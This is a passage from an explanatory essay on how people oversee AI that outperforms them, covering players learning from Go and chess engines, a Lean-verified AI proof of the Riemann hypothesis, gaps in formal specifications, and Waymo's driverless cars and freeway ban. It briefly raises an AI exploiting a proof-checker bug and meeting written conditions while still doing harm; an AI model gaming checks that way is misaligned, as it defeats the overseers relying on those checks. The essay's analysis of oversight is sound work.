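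The study had no group of professionals who lacked access to AI, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Still, a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years is hard to explain any other way. KataGo's estimates also assume very strong play for the rest of the game, so the gain in games between people may be larger or smaller than 0.6 points.

### How far people can keep up

A chess program may be stronger than people because it uses better ideas or because it calculates more. A grandmaster can learn and reuse those ideas, but can't learn to examine thousands of positions a second.

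Even a program's ideas may become harder to translate into human terms as it improves. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may use ideas that people do not have, or represent familiar ideas in a form the researchers' method could not detect.

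People also need time to learn. The rules of Go stay the same, and professionals study the game full time. Suppose a programmer needs six months to learn a new coding agent's techniques, but the developer replaces the agent every three months. By then, the agent in use will be two versions newer, and the lessons will be useful only if it still works in much the same way.

Teaching can also weaken oversight. The grandmasters' puzzle answers counted as right when they matched AlphaZero's, and people who learn this way will agree with an AI more often, including when it is wrong. The risk is small in chess, where players soon find out whether a move works. But a doctor who learned to diagnose by copying an AI would be a poor check on it, unless someone compared the AI's diagnoses with what happened to the patients.

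Teaching is the wrong remedy for people who already know enough. For example, the drivers who hit a stationary car while looking straight at it already knew how to steer.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

A judge doesn't always need to understand the AI's work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

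Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. There was a four-page note but no published paper, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish the proof. The people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

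They could do this because Lean proofs are formal. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step has to follow by a fixed rule from an axiom or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step without needing any mathematical insight. It applies the same rules whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote the proof, so making an invalid argument persuasive doesn't help it pass.

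Others repeated the check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one try unless asked to.

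Using several checkers makes this less likely, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche to check Alpöge's proof.

### What people still have to check

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement. People have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

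for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check and people may believe it proves more than it does.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

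The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because people had already written the formal statement and experts had vetted it for Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this work. After Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that it matched the theorem he had proved. The judges therefore had to understand the statement and its definitions, which were far shorter than the proof. No AI had chosen the statement or definitions to make its own task easier.

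Other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its formal version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated definitions.

Outsiders may also lack the hardware to run a check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to provide temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores, so the outside judge depended on the company for equipment. Dozens of people, however, compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for themselves.

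Machine checking lets mathematicians rely on the result without understanding why it is true or whether the method would solve other problems. To understand that, they need a guide they can read. Rubinstein is writing one, but the version of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November, which may make the guide easier to write.

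### Why policies have no proof checker

Most policies are like the ten-year company plan in that no list of conditions can show they are good. Suppose a city asks an AI for a traffic plan that cuts the average journey time by 10%. A computer could confirm that the plan does this in a simulation, but not that real drivers would behave like simulated ones, or that residents would accept losing a bus route to make car journeys faster.

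Some software is closer to mathematics, in that a programmer can prove, for example, that a sorting program always puts its output in order. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to prove that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody could list everything that matters in a hospital's booking system. A more capable AI may also be better at finding a solution that meets every written condition and still does harm. Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine therefore also applies to the conditions they give a proof checker.

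Engineers can still check parts of a larger plan by machine, such as whether a coding agent's change could ever expose a password. But a person who relies on the checker may stop looking for faults it doesn't test for. Machine checking is little help to a driver or pilot who suddenly has to take over, because they can know that the automation's past actions met its specification and still not know what to do next.

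### Cars with no driver

Waymo's driverless taxis avoid the takeover problem because nobody has to take over the driving, so passengers can sleep or read. If a car cannot handle a situation, it has to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre itself, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

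These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from removing the handover, because the cars may also drive better than people and are not distracted by phones. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with the same cars handing over to human drivers. The figures also do not show that the cars are superhuman, since they were not compared with the best drivers.

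Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to settle questions about the rarest crashes. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over that distance, with about a 7% chance of having none. A driverless fleet with no fatal crashes over the same distance might therefore have been lucky rather than safer than human drivers in this respect.

### The construction-zone incidents

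A car designed to stop when it can't handle a situation must first detect that it can't. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states but kept operating on city streets.

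Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents. In June, it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones. Officials imposed the ban because they concluded that earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not solved the problem, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

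Waymo's safety record does not show that the ban was unjustified. The company began driving passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, so other roads probably account for most of the 270 million miles. Injury crash counts also exclude cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone, however close they come to the workers.

The incidents also show a drawback of using the same software in every car. If the software misreads a row of cones, every car that comes along may make the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misreads them, most of the others will probably still read them correctly. However, a successful correction to the software can reach the whole fleet.

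### The people who remain in control

Driverless taxi services still use people as remote assistants. For example, if a car's software cannot determine whether it may drive around a parked lorry, the car can stop and request help. Because the car is stationary, the assistant has time to study the camera images, unlike a driver who must suddenly take over. If each car requests help once an hour and each answer takes two minutes, one assistant can serve up to 30 cars. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights, all 30 may request help at once.

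A remote assistant cannot help a car that fails to detect a problem and so does not request help, but regulators can still act. California's officials banned the cars from freeways six days after the first of the November incidents, based on what the cars had done. They did not have to understand how the cars made decisions or respond within seconds. Before lifting the ban, they want proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is now testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who face the old problem of staying alert while a car mostly drives itself.

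The main drawback of removing the driver is that nobody in the car is responsible for correcting a mistake as it happens, and a regulator can only prevent later ones. Relying on later correction may be acceptable when each mistake affects a few people and is easy to see, but not when a single failure could cause a disaster.

Removing the handover also requires something safe for the AI to do when it cannot continue. A car can usually pull over, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. A coding agent can often stop without harm, but if it stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, someone may have to finish the job.
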